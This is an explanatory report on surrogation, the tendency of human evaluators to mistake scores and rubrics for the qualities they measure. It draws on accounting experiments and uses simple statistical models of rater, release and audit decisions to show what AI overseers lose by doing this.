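# Surrogation among human evaluators of AI systems and its effect on oversight

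## What surrogation is, and who judges AI systems

Surrogation is the tendency to treat a measure as if it were the thing it stands for. The term comes from management accounting, the study of the figures that firms use to run themselves, and the usual example is a customer survey. A firm wants satisfied customers but cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it sends out a questionnaire and averages the answers. After a while, a manager begins to think of the average as customer satisfaction. The manager then welcomes a higher score whether or not customers are more satisfied, and gives little weight to complaints that the survey doesn't capture.

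People who judge AI systems are in a similar position to managers. They want to know whether a system is helpful or safe, but they cannot observe either quality directly, so they rely on scores, rubrics and test results. It would not be surprising if they also mistook these measures for the qualities themselves. But nobody appears to have run a surrogation experiment on them, and applying the findings about managers to them is an argument by analogy that needs its own support.

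### Where the term comes from

A construct is a quality that people care about but cannot observe directly, such as satisfaction, helpfulness or safety. A measure is a score, rubric, checklist or test that someone has chosen to stand for a construct. For example, the survey average is a measure of satisfaction, and the share of dangerous requests that a chatbot refuses is a measure of safety.

The word "surrogation" comes from a term used by the accounting theorist Yuji Ijiri. In a 1975 passage that Akinyele (2019) quotes in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Ijiri used "surrogates" for things people use "to convey information about the state of something else". On this view, a figure is useful only for representing something. The term is neutral. Every number in a set of accounts is a surrogate, which causes no trouble as long as readers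 remember it.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, used the term surrogation for what happens when managers do not fully appreciate that measures only represent a construct, and "act as though the measures were the construct of interest". They proposed attribute substitution (answering a hard question by unknowingly answering an easier one) as the mechanism. In two experiments, they found that managers surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure than when it depended on several. Their 2013 paper, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, similarly described managers who lose sight of the construct and then treat the measures as if they were the construct.

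Both definitions combine a state of mind with a behavior, but an observer sees only the behavior, which other states of mind can also produce. A manager who works to raise the survey score may have forgotten about the customers, or may remember them and want the bonus. Researchers do not always distinguish these cases. Akinyele, for example, says that university teachers who give higher grades late in the term to get better student evaluations have surrogated the evaluations for good teaching. Some may have, but others may know the difference and simply want better evaluations.

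### Four things that look like surrogation

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to lose its link to the construct once people use it as a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a pattern found in statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways this happens into four types. The simplest requires only that the measure M equal the goal G plus noise. Picking the cases with the highest M then favors lucky noise as well as high G, so the true quality of the chosen cases falls short of their scores on average. If G and the noise are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, a case that scores 2 has an expected G of 1.

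The other three mechanisms require more than noise. In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes the measure to values where nobody has checked its relation to the goal. In the causal mechanism, an intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, as when a teacher raises students' grades by changing them, without improving learning. In the adversarial mechanism, someone with different aims exploits the measure. In the standard example, which may be apocryphal, the British in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it.

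Goodhart's law concerns the measure, and it can apply even when nobody is confused about what the measure means. A statistician who knows the noise formula can discount every score correctly and will still see the top scorers fall short of their original scores. Surrogation happens in a person's mind and doesn't require any pressure on the measure. A manager can mistake a survey score for satisfaction itself on the first morning, before anyone has tried to raise the score.

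*Operational distortion* means changing one's decisions to raise a measure without improving the construct, whether or not one believes the two are the same. Strategic Finance's *Let Me Explain!* gives the case of an IT help desk that judges technicians by the number of tickets they close per shift. The technicians take the easy tickets, and hard problems sit in the queue for weeks. They may dislike working this way, and they have surrogated only if they come to believe that closing many tickets is good service.

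The same article describes an experiment by the accounting researcher Jeremiah Bentley that shows how to distinguish conduct from belief. Experienced chess players studied boards from unfinished games and bet on who would win. Alongside each board they saw the material count, a tally of the remaining pieces that ignores their positions. Bentley had a better measure, the score from a chess engine, which also accounts for position. In one pair of games the engine scores were almost identical, 4.34 and 4.36, but the material count was 4 in the first game and 0 in the second. A good player should bet about the same on both. Someone who bets more on the first is relying on the material count, and Bentley measured this reliance as the average bet on games of the first type minus the average bet on games of the second.

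The players bet in three phases, first for themselves, then on behalf of a boss, then for themselves again. The boss divided a bonus among them after seeing the material counts and the bets, but never saw the boards. Among players who had no chance to explain their bets, the lean towards material grew in the second phase. This increase was operational distortion, because the players were giving the boss what the boss could check. They kept leaning on material in the third phase, even though there was no boss to impress and it could only hurt their own payout. Strategic Finance interprets this persistence as surrogation, a change in what the players believed about the material count. Greed can't explain it, though habit might explain some of it.

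A measure has *poor construct validity* when the evidence does little to support reading it as a measure of its construct. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Suppose testers count how often a language model gives harmful answers in high-stakes medical scenarios. The count provides a fair amount of evidence about the model's safety in those scenarios. The broader claim that the model is trustworthy, or ready for release, holds up only if the scenarios cover the range of possible harms and the scoring fits medical standards. The further a claim goes beyond what testers measured, the more evidence it needs.

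So a test can be good for a small claim and poor for a large one. If every reader knows that the test fits a claim poorly, its validity for that claim is still bad, but there is no surrogation. Readers can also surrogate on a fairly good measure if they forget the remaining gap between the measure and what it stands for.

Most people are practicing *reasonable reliance* most of the time. No one can re-interview every customer, and an evaluator who refused to use imperfect measures would have none to use. Even the historian Jerry Muller, one of the critics discussed in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don't Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business*, blames "not metrics, but metric fixation". Similarly, Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an AI test too narrow to support a grand claim may still support a modest one, and that throwing it out wastes information. A person who relies on a score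 is not surrogating if she has some idea how far off it could be and would change her mind on contrary evidence.

### A working test

The test below is for telling whether a particular case is surrogation. It is original to this report and draws on the designs of the accounting experiments, but none of those studies lists the conditions.

1. Someone has designated a measure to stand for a construct.
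2. The evaluator has information, in a form she can use, about a gap between the measure and the construct.
3. Her judgement follows the measure anyway.
4. She gains nothing by following it.

Under the second condition, people who had only the score to go on do not count as surrogating. A boss who saw only the material count in a chess game, for example, could hardly have relied on anything else. Bentley's chess players could see the whole board, so their lean towards the material count is evidence of surrogation.

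The fourth condition matters most, and one of Akinyele's own experiments shows why. Eighty online participants played the manager of a water treatment plant and chose among nine treatment options that traded cost savings against water quality. Half received a fixed sum, while the other half received 20% of the savings and chose options with bigger savings. Akinyele interprets the difference as surrogation, but participants who earned a share of the savings had an obvious reason to favor savings knowingly.

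Some cases apparently still meet the fourth condition, even though measures and rewards so often come together. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper on measurement and cognitive effort, reports that the presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, even with no pay attached.

The test is strict and will miss real cases. A release manager whose bonus depends on a score may well have lost sight of safety, but the bonus makes it impossible to know. The reward may also be social, as when an evaluator follows the score because her colleagues want to ship on Friday. Meeting all four conditions doesn't prove what an evaluator was thinking, since a tired reviewer who skimmed the contrary evidence would meet them too. The conditions identify cases where surrogation is the leading explanation.

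### One reviewer, one score

A reviewer might have to judge whether a chatbot is safe to release. Her file shows that the model refused 98% of the dangerous requests in a safety test. It also contains transcripts in which the model gave harmful answers.

| What the reviewer does | How the test sorts it |
|---|---|
| Reads the transcripts, then calls the model safe because it refuses 98% of the time. She has no reason for setting the transcripts aside, and nothing to gain. | Surrogation. All four conditions hold. |
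| Reports the 98%, describes the harmful answers and asks for a delay. | No surrogation. Her judgement took account of the gap. |
| Calls the model safe after checking that the harmful answers came from an older version and that the new one refuses the same requests. | Reasonable reliance. |
| Believes the model is dangerous, but has it trained on the test's own questions because her bonus depends on the rate. | Operational distortion. |
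| Calls the model safe on the score alone, because nobody sent her the transcripts. | No surrogation. The second condition fails, though the procedure is a bad one. |
| Calls the model safe, seems to mean it, and earns a bonus if the model ships. | Undecided. The fourth condition fails. |

The transcripts give the reviewer information that the 98% score doesn't, whether they came from the test or from elsewhere. If the test had 1,000 requests, the model answered 20 of them, and the transcripts may be among those 20. The score then already includes them, but it counts a tasteless joke and working instructions for a poison as one failure each. The transcripts may instead come from outside the test, for example from users who framed the request as a story, which would show a way of asking that the test didn't cover.

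The reviewers in the first and third rows of the table could look identical on a sign-off form, since both tick "safe". A test based on Bentley's design could tell them apart by giving many reviewers the same 98% score, varying the transcripts from trivial to serious, and checking whether the verdicts change. If the verdicts stay the same, the reviewers are judging the score.

### Measures and cues

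Much of what sways a judgement of an AI answer is a cue, a visible feature such as length or a confident tone that nobody designated as a measure of anything. A rater who prefers the longer of two answers, without noticing that length is the reason, has substituted an easily seen quality for one that is harder to judge. This resembles surrogation and may share a mechanism with it, but it does not meet the first condition, because no one told the rater to treat length as a measure of helpfulness.

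An instruction can turn a cue into a measure. If a company's rating guide awards a point for "thoroughness" to any answer of three paragraphs or more, length has become a measure. A rater who knowingly gives the point to three paragraphs of padding may be surrogating, or, if her supervisor checks her scores against the guide, she may just be obeying it. Because cues and measures differ, a study showing that length sways raters is direct evidence about cues but only indirect evidence of surrogation.

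### Raters, developers and auditors

An evaluator here is anyone who judges an AI system. There are three main groups, and they look at quite different things.

Raters judge individual answers. They may be contractors, specialists such as doctors or programmers, or ordinary users who click a thumbs-up. In a common task, the rater sees two answers to the same request and says which is better, often using a rubric or guidelines that break "better" into parts such as accuracy and harmlessness. The rubric is the rater's measure. The rater also sees the answer itself, so she often has at least some of the information the second condition requires, although she may lack the knowledge or time to spot a subtle error.

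Developers use these choices for training. They first build a reward model, a model trained on human ratings to predict which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a number r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices that raters made. The developers then train the AI system to produce answers with high r, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting behaviour. Developers also train on ratings by other models and on tasks that a computer can check. But where they use human ratings, a habit that many raters share can pass into the reward model and from there into the system's behaviour, including its answers to requests no rater saw.

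A rater's preference is a judgement about helpfulness, but the developer who receives a table of these preferences uses them as a measure of helpfulness. The reward model's score is a further measure built on those preferences.

Developers judge whole models when deciding which version to keep, what to train next and whether to release. They use reward-model scores, win rates against earlier versions, results on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and refusal rates like the 98% above. Salaudeen and colleagues note that organisations use such measures to steer resources and further training, and warn that if the measure is poorly chosen, the extra training may amount to "teaching to the test". Their warning concerns validity and Goodhart's law. Whether developers also come to treat the score as the quality it is meant to measure is a separate question, and it is harder to study because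 they usually have a stake in the result.

Auditors and regulators judge the developer's claims, and sometimes its procedures, more than the model's answers. They get test reports, safety documents and checklists, but may not get access to the model. Akinyele suggests that financial auditors, who must follow a set audit programme, can easily mistake completing the programme for doing a good audit, even though the programme is only the minimum. This is an illustration, not a finding, and it concerns financial audits, but an AI auditor with a list of required tests is in an at least comparable position.

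The law can also supply the measure. Salaudeen and colleagues point out that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk, and a higher classification brings considerably more obligations. They worry about "a false sense of security" if the benchmarks fail to capture the risk. An official who applies the benchmark because the statute requires it has not surrogated, even if the benchmark is bad. She would be surrogating only if she had evidence of a danger that the benchmark missed, was free to act on it, and still treated the classification as the risk itself.

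## Why people substitute measures for constructs, and what an overseer loses

A reviewer might call a model safe because it refuses 98% of dangerous requests, even though transcripts in the same file suggest otherwise. She may have answered an easier question than the one she faced, acted on the score for so long that she came to believe in it, or never looked properly at the transcripts. Each explanation has its own theory, and each theory implies a different remedy.

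### Answering an easier question

Attribute substitution, which Choi and colleagues proposed as the mechanism for surrogation, comes from the psychology of judgement. In *Representativeness Revisited* (2012, first published in 2002), Kahneman and Frederick set three requirements for it. The quality a person wants to judge must be hard to bring to mind, a related quality must come to mind easily, and the person's slower, deliberate thinking must fail to catch the substitution. A safety score fits this pattern well. Safety is abstract, a score of 98% is easy to read off the page, and the score is relevant enough to safety that the substitution goes unnoticed. The organisation also supplies the easier quality when it designates the score as its measure of safety.

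Daniel Kahneman described a strict test of the idea in his Nobel lecture (Nobel Prize, 2018). Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W., who was orderly, dull and fond of science fiction. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another estimated how many students each field had. The sketch made Tom resemble students in the smaller fields, so the rankings by resemblance and size had a correlation of −0.65. A third group, made up of psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. They were told that the sketch was based on dubious personality tests from his schooldays, so they had good reason to rely on field size instead. But their ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the one by resemblance.

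Kahneman argues that people who make such substitutions know what the question is, but "simply fail to notice that they are answering a different one". He considers the alternative that they understood the question differently, but finds it implausible that educated people think probability means similarity. That reply is weaker for surrogation, because a rater who hears "helpful" might reasonably think her employer means "scores well on our guide". An experiment on raters would therefore have to establish how they understood the question.

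If substitution causes surrogation, a measure should sway people even when nobody pays them to raise it, and the seminar paper *Surrogation* reports that it does. Deliberate thinking should reduce surrogation, and *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* (Black, Kirwan and colleagues, 2022) links longer response times to less of it. Time pressure and a second task weaken deliberate thinking, according to the Nobel Prize lecture. Statistical training should help only when something reminds people to use it, and even then their corrections should usually be too small, because their first impression anchors their judgment.

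The order in which reviewers see the evidence should matter too. In a survey that Kahneman cites, students' answers about their general happiness had almost no correlation with the number of dates they had been on in the past month when the happiness question came first. When the question about dates came first, the correlation was 0.66. This suggests, but does not show, that a reviewer who sees the 98% before reading the transcripts will lean on it more than one who reads the transcripts first.

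### Coming to believe in the score

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions contradict their beliefs. They can relieve it by changing either one. The accounting researcher Robert Bloomfield proposed a link between dissonance and surrogation. For example, a manager who spends months raising a score that she considers a poor measure can feel better by deciding that it is a good one. On this account, the behavior comes before the belief, as Jeremiah Bentley found in his chess players. Bentley also found a larger effect among people with a strong preference for consistency, as one would expect if dissonance contributes to surrogation.

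On this account, an organisation that removed a bonus tied to a measure would remove employees' reason to pursue the measure, but they could still believe that it is the construct. Strategic Finance warns that the problem may get worse when employees with such beliefs are promoted and pass them on.

Beliefs can also change to match behaviour without any discomfort. Self-perception theory holds that people work out their own attitudes partly by observing what they do. *A theoretical review of the Proteus effect*, which covers how avatars influence their users, explains that this theory suits people whose inner views are vague, while dissonance theory suits people whose beliefs clearly contradict their actions. Both kinds of people presumably judge AI systems. A new rater with no firm idea of what "helpful" means might adopt the rating guide's definition. A safety engineer who signs off on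 a test she considers inadequate faces the kind of contradiction that dissonance theory describes.

*Vicarious Dissonance*, a meta-analysis, calls it a thinking error to treat attitude change as proof of dissonance, and recommends more direct evidence, such as physiological measurements, thinking aloud and interviews. The chess players' persistence could therefore reflect dissonance, self-perception or habit.

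### Looking at less of the evidence

A simpler possibility is that a measure narrows attention. *The Role of Visual Attention in the Managerial Judgment of Balanced‐Scorecard Performance* (Chen, Jermias and Panggabean, 2016) used an eye tracker to record how long managers looked at different figures while evaluating performance. Those who looked more at the measures tied to a strategy were more likely to make decisions that served it. In another eye-tracking experiment, with 153 students and 1,071 decisions, university rankings led the students to process the underlying performance information less.

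On this account, the reviewer of the 98% score goes wrong before she forms any judgement, because she barely looks at the transcripts. But gaze can be a result of judgement as well as a cause, since a reviewer who has already made up her mind has little reason to keep reading. To show that inattention causes the error, an experimenter would have to direct reviewers' attention, for instance by making some of them read every transcript.

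### Observations that would tell the accounts apart

The table shows what each account implies for reviewers who receive a safety score and some transcripts that contradict it. Reviewers "lean" on the score if their verdict follows it more closely than the transcripts justify.

| What the experimenter does | Attribute substitution | Cognitive dissonance | Narrowed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows the score to people who have never acted on it and gain nothing from it | They lean on it | They don't lean on it yet | They lean on it and spend less time on the transcripts |
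| Has people give verdicts to a boss who sees only the score, then lets them judge freely | Little lasting change | They lean more afterwards, especially if they value consistency | Little lasting change, unless they keep reading less |
| Makes everyone read the transcripts closely | Some lean may remain | Those who already acted on the score still lean | Most of the lean disappears |
| Reminds people of the score's gaps just before the verdict | They lean less | Those who already acted on the score change least | Little change, unless they go back and read |

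The evidence so far doesn't show whether dissonance or substitution better explains surrogation. Dissonance can't easily explain surrogation on a measure that isn't tied to pay and hasn't yet influenced anyone's behavior. Substitution alone doesn't readily explain why Bentley's players relied more on the material count after working for a boss than before, although practice may have made the count come to mind more readily. More than one mechanism may well be involved, and nobody appears to have compared them in evaluators of AI.

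### A small model of the loss

Whatever the mechanism, we can calculate what a person loses by treating a score as the construct. The illustrative model here uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy and don't describe any real test.

Let C be a system's true safety, where higher values are safer. Across systems, C is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. A test gives the score M = C + e, where e is a random error, independent of C, that also has mean 0 and variance 1.

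A careful overseer knows that half of the variance in scores is error. She gives equal weight to the score and to her prior knowledge that the average system is at 0. Her estimate of C is therefore M/2, with a remaining variance of 1/2. An overseer who surrogates takes C to equal M.

Suppose the score is 1. The careful estimate is 0.5, and there is about a 24% chance that the system is less safe than average, because the average, 0, lies 0.71 standard deviations below the estimate. The surrogating overseer thinks the system is at 1 and sees no such risk. An overseer who accounted for the size of the error but didn't pull the estimate towards the average would still put the risk too low, at 16%.

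Over many systems, the careful overseer's average squared error is 1/2 and the surrogating overseer's is 1. An overseer who ignores the test and always guesses 0 also averages 1, so by this measure a person who takes the score at face value gets no benefit from having it.

Surrogation can harm decisions less than estimates. If the rule is to release any system that seems safer than average, both overseers release the same systems, because M/2 is positive whenever M is. They can disagree when the threshold is higher. If it is 0.75, the surrogating overseer releases the system that scored 1, but the careful one holds it back because the system has only a 36% chance of meeting the threshold.

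The difference is larger with a second piece of evidence. Suppose specialists read the transcripts and give the system a rating S of −1. This rating is as noisy as the test, but its error is independent. The careful estimate is now (M + S)/3, which is 0, and the chance that the system is below average rises from 24% to 50%. The surrogating overseer's estimate stays at 1. This case also best fits the working test for surrogation, because she has the information about the gap in front of her.

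If both overseers had M and S for every system and released those that seemed better than average, they would disagree about one system in six. About 20% of the systems the careful overseer released would be below average, compared with 25% for the other. The gap is small in this model, even though the other overseer discards half her evidence, because M is a decent test and the threshold for release is the average.

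### Choosing the best of many

Developers rarely test one system in isolation. They compare many versions and keep the best, and this makes the mistake more expensive.

Among 100 candidates from the model, the one with the highest M will score about 3.5 on average, but its expected safety is only about 1.8. Both overseers choose this candidate, since halving every score leaves the order unchanged, but they disagree about how safe it is. If the bar for release were 3, the surrogating overseer would usually release it and the careful one would usually refuse. The more candidates there are, the more the top score overstates expected safety, from about 0.7 for the best of 4 to 1.25 for the best of 16 and 1.8 for the best of 100.

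This is the simplest form of Goodhart's law, which Manheim and Garrabrant consider unavoidable with any inexact measure. Statisticians call the resulting disappointment the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, where the mean winning bid was $10.01. Groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some of the profit that theory predicted. People evidently don't discount their estimates enough on their own, at least when they have many competitors.

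The effect is visible in AI testing. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) examined a snapshot of results for 173 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks. It estimates that luck in the choice of tasks accounted for 0.9 points of the two tied leaders' 79.2% score. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of them by less than 0.9 points.

A score can overstate accuracy much more when the test is small. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scored better. When the loop reused the same 16 test items, the final score exceeded accuracy on 600 separate items by 13 to 20 points. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

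These results show how much a reader would get wrong by forgetting the difference between score and ability. They don't show that surrogation occurred, because we can't tell from inflated scores what anyone believed about them.

### Why more raters may not help

Organisations often respond to unreliable ratings by collecting more of them. This works only for errors that the raters don't share.

Suppose n raters judge the same system. Each rating equals C, plus an error b that all the raters share, plus the rater's own random error with variance σ². Averaging shrinks the raters' own errors but leaves b untouched, so the expected squared error of the average is

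b² + σ²/n.

With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, the error falls from 1.25 with a single rater to 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 with n = 25. Another 75 raters would only reduce it to 0.26, and no number of raters could reduce it below 0.25.

The ratings would also look more accurate than they are. An overseer would calculate a standard error of 0.2 from the scatter among 25 raters, when the typical error is about 0.54. High agreement among raters is much less reassuring if they all follow a guide that rewards padding than if they judge independently. Surrogation would make this worse, because raters who treat the guide as helpfulness no longer supply the independent judgement that might expose its faults.

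A shared error b matters less in comparisons if it is the same for both systems, because it cancels when the overseer subtracts one rating from the other. But a guide that rewards padding produces a larger error for the system that pads more. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) makes the equivalent point about language models that act as judges. If the judge is equally accurate on the old and new versions of a product, its errors only rescale the measured improvement. If its accuracy differs between them, a worse version can look better, and adding test tasks makes the wrong answer more precise.

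### Three places where the error can enter

In AI oversight, a person can mistake a measure for its construct when producing training labels, deciding on a release, or giving outside assurance, and the consequences are different in each case.

If raters label training data by following a guide instead of their own judgement of helpfulness, they share the guide's errors. The reward model learns these errors, and training magnifies them by favouring answers that benefit from them. Even without these errors, a reward model is an imperfect measure of quality. In best-of-n selection, a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward score. *Decision System Engineering* reports that as n increases, the score keeps rising, while a better measure of quality peaks and then falls.

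At release, an overseer has to use a score to decide whether to approve a system, usually the winner of many comparisons. If she doesn't discount the score, she approves systems that a careful reader of the same file would hold back. She may also not notice the mistake. Schultzberg notes that once a team ships changes on test scores alone, it no longer measures how those changes affect users, so it can't tell whether the scores still predict anything.

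Outside assurance ought to supply the second signal, S, but its value depends on its errors being independent of the developer's. If an auditor obtains an independent result of 1 alongside the developer's 1, the careful estimate in the model rises from 0.5 to 0.67. If she reruns the developer's test and inherits the same error, the estimate stays at 0.5, and a regulator who counts the rerun as separate confirmation would be too confident. An auditor who equates safety with passing the test has no reason to look for a different kind of evidence.

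### What the model leaves out, and when one score is enough

The model makes several generous assumptions. It assumes that the careful overseer knows exactly how noisy the test is, which few real overseers do. It treats safety as a single number with a bell-shaped distribution, although the worst harms may be rare and extreme. It also assumes that people discount either perfectly or not at all, when most probably fall somewhere between. Some evidence suggests that models of this kind get the size of selection effects about right. Hu and Tang used a similar model. For changes that their 16-item loops accepted in the first round, it implied an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the observed average was 9.1. In individual settings, though, it was off by several points, and where a loop accepted its first change only after earlier rejections, the model implied 9.6 points against an observed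 6.3.

A more serious limitation of the model is that a higher M always means a higher expected C, so it can't reproduce the fall in quality seen in best-of-n selection. For quality to fall, the score has to leave out something that matters and that competes for the same resources. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness and beauty, whose sum is the true value. The proxy counts only happiness, and pursuing it as far as resources allow leaves happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at 0. The total falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each. Whether single-minded pursuit of a proxy does harm therefore depends on the starting point and on how far the neglected good can fall.

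One could also object that relying on M is not a fault, since second opinions take money and time, and a sensible overseer will often do without one. The model supports this. Suppose that releasing a system brings a benefit of C (a loss if C is negative) and holding it back brings 0. If the score is 0, the overseer's decision could go either way, and seeing S is worth 0.16 to her. At a score of 1 it is worth only 0.02, and at 3 practically nothing, because S would almost never change her decision.

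The second signal becomes more valuable if a dangerous release does more damage than a needless delay. Schultzberg proposes a rule for product changes that allows for this: ship a change if the chance of a non-positive effect is below a set limit, drop it if the chance of a positive effect is below that limit, and otherwise run a more expensive test on users. With a limit of 5%, the overseer in the model would release on M alone if M were above about 2.3, reject if it were below about −2.3, and get a second signal for scores in between, such as 1.

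It is therefore reasonable for an overseer to rely on M alone because S costs too much. She still puts the system that scored 1 at 0.5, and would revise her view if she got S for free. A surrogating overseer would not read S even if it were already in the file, and would never pay for it, whatever the score or the stakes, because she believes she already knows C from M.

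## Laboratory experiments with managers

Theorists can assume that an overseer mistakes a score for what it measures, but only experiments can show whether people do so. In the accounting experiments, a participant typically plays a manager who knows the firm's goal, sees a measure of it, and chooses between options that raise the measure and options that do more for the goal. Participants who follow the measure may have confused it with the goal, but they may also want a bonus, want to please the experimenter, or sensibly regard the measure as the best information they have. The experiments differ mainly in how many of these other explanations they rule out.

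### Pay tied to one measure or to several

Managers in the 2012 experiments by Choi and colleagues surrogated less when their pay depended on several measures instead of one, and a hypothetical example shows why this might have happened. Suppose a firm wants satisfied customers and bases a manager's pay on a survey score alone. She can start treating the score as satisfaction itself without noticing. If her pay also depends on the number of repeat purchases and the number of complaints, and the three measures sometimes conflict, she has to ask what they are all supposed to measure, which reminds her of satisfaction.

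Financial incentives could also produce this pattern. If a $300 bonus depends on the survey alone, an extra point on the survey is worth three times as much to the manager as it would be if the firm split the bonus equally among three measures. A manager who never confused the survey score with what it measures would still work harder to raise it in the first case. Comparing one measure with several therefore can't establish surrogation by itself.

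Choi and colleagues therefore changed how participants were paid. Participants kept favouring the measure after the incentive was removed, and also when maximising it meant giving up money. They did so even where the highest-scoring choice worked against the strategy.

A simple formula shows why these changes matter. Suppose option A beats option B by d points on the measure, but B is better for the construct by an amount g. Let w be the weight a manager gives to each point because she mistakes the score for the construct, and let b be the weight she gives it because of her pay. She chooses A if

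(w + b) × d > g.

With d = 10 and g = 4, she chooses A whenever w + b is more than 0.4. If her bonus makes b equal to 0.5, she chooses A even when w is zero, so we can't infer anything about her beliefs from her choice. Without a bonus, she chooses A only if w is above 0.4. If choosing A costs her money and b is −0.2, w has to be above 0.6. Choosing A is therefore much better evidence of surrogation when it costs the manager money.

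A cost also helps to rule out inertia. A participant whose bonus disappears has no reason to reconsider, and might repeat her last answer to finish sooner. Losing money by repeating it would give her a reason. That reason may not be strong, since laboratory payments are usually small and some participants will prefer losing a little money to working through the problem again.

### Testing the pay effect at a water plant

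Akinyele's water-treatment experiment tested the effect of pay with different participants and a different task. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for money. All of them got $2.50 for taking part. Those on fixed pay got another $5 whatever they chose, and the others got 20% of the savings, converted from an experimental currency. Every option kept the number of microorganisms within the acceptable range, but participants were told that poorer water could seriously affect the very old, the very young and people in bad health. Akinyele measured surrogation by the number of the option each participant chose, from 1 to 9, with higher numbers meaning bigger savings and poorer water.

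The experiment also varied the organisation's culture. Half the participants read that the city council was controlling and rigid, and wanted the largest possible savings regardless of the consultant's warnings, as long as the water stayed within the range. The other half read that the council was flexible and also wanted large savings, but would consider the warnings. Akinyele expected the controlling culture to increase surrogation.

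| Average option chosen (standard deviation, number of people) | Controlling council | Flexible council |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | 4.85 (2.58, 20) | 4.26 (2.38, 19) |
| 20% of the savings | 7.20 (2.26, 20) | 6.76 (2.41, 21) |

Across both cultures, the average rose from 4.56 options on fixed pay to 6.98 with a share of the savings (F = 20.22, p < 0.001). The difference is about one standard deviation, which is large for a psychology experiment. The estimate is rough because there were only 80 people, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from the published figures runs from about 0.5 to 1.5 standard deviations.

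The average choice differed little between the two cultures. It was 6.03 under the controlling council and 5.58 under the flexible one, a gap that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.345). The confidence interval for the gap extends from about −0.6 to 1.5 options, so a moderate effect remains possible. Whether culture changes the effect of pay is even less certain. Pay raised the average choice by 2.35 options under the controlling council and by 2.50 under the flexible one, and the difference between those two figures is uncertain by more than two options either way.

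The participants had at least understood the descriptions. Agreement with a statement that the council was controlling and rigid averaged 6.35 in the group that had read this description and 2.58 in the other group. Akinyele suggests that participants may have understood the culture without internalising it, or that the immediate effect of the pay scheme may have overpowered it. Both explanations are plausible, because reading two sentences about an imaginary council is a weak substitute for working under a real one for years.

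The larger problem is calling the result surrogation. The bonus was an obvious incentive, and savings were a competing goal in this task, not a measure of safe water. The scenario also put the participant in charge of cutting costs. Under the controlling council, a participant who chose the option with the biggest savings was also doing what her employer wanted.

The task also had no right answer. The people on fixed pay chose options near the middle of the range on average, but that doesn't make the middle correct. The results show that the two groups differed, but not which of them, if either, was making a mistake.

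Akinyele explains the effect of pay by inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain sight while concentrating on something else, as when a driver watching the traffic light doesn't see a pedestrian. But the outcome in this experiment was a choice among options, and a participant could have noticed the warning about vulnerable residents, thought about it, and taken the money. Akinyele allows for this, writing that managers may surrogate "consciously or subconsciously". Under the working test's stricter terms, the conscious version is operational distortion rather than surrogation, so the experiment is good evidence that pay changes what people do but weak evidence that it changes what they believe.

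Akinyele also presents the result as confirming the earlier finding about single measures, but it confirms only part of that finding. The water-plant experiment compared a bonus with a fixed sum and paid no group based on several measures of the same goal, so it does not test whether adding measures helps.

### A measure with no pay attached

Black, Meservy and colleagues (2022) found in *Surrogation Fundamentals* that a measure can mislead managers even when no bonus depends on it. This happened even after managers learned that the measure counted the same as other measures towards their pay. Evaluators on a salary or a flat fee may therefore also be prone to surrogation. The seminar paper *Surrogation* reports the same result and appears to be an earlier version, so the two count as one finding.

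One objection is that showing someone a measure implies that they should use it. People usually assume they are given information for a reason. A manager who finds a survey score in her file may conclude that head office cares about it and follow it out of obedience. Telling managers that the measure has no special importance weakens this explanation but does not rule it out, because they may not believe what they are told.

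Another objection is that new information ought to change people's decisions, so managers who choose differently after seeing a measure may just be using it. The survey score is some evidence of satisfaction, and a manager would be wrong to ignore it. Following the measure is an error only when it conflicts with better information that the manager also has. The evidence for surrogation therefore comes from cases where the measure supports one choice and the strategy clearly supports the other.

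The seminar paper adds that surrogating takes less mental effort than not surrogating. If so, people surrogate by default, and an evaluator has to make an effort to avoid it each time she makes a judgement. Surrogation would then probably be more common late in a long shift and among reviewers with many files to read.

### Effort and brain activity

Black and colleagues address this idea about effort more directly in a brain-imaging study. They used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, while participants processed phrases that named measures or strategic objectives. As an invented example, an objective might be "satisfied customers" and its measure "average survey score".

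Some regions of the brain respond more to concrete words such as "hammer" than to abstract ones such as "justice", and other regions do the opposite. Black and colleagues found that the regions that respond more to concrete words were also more active for measures than for objectives, while the regions that respond more to abstract words were less active for measures.

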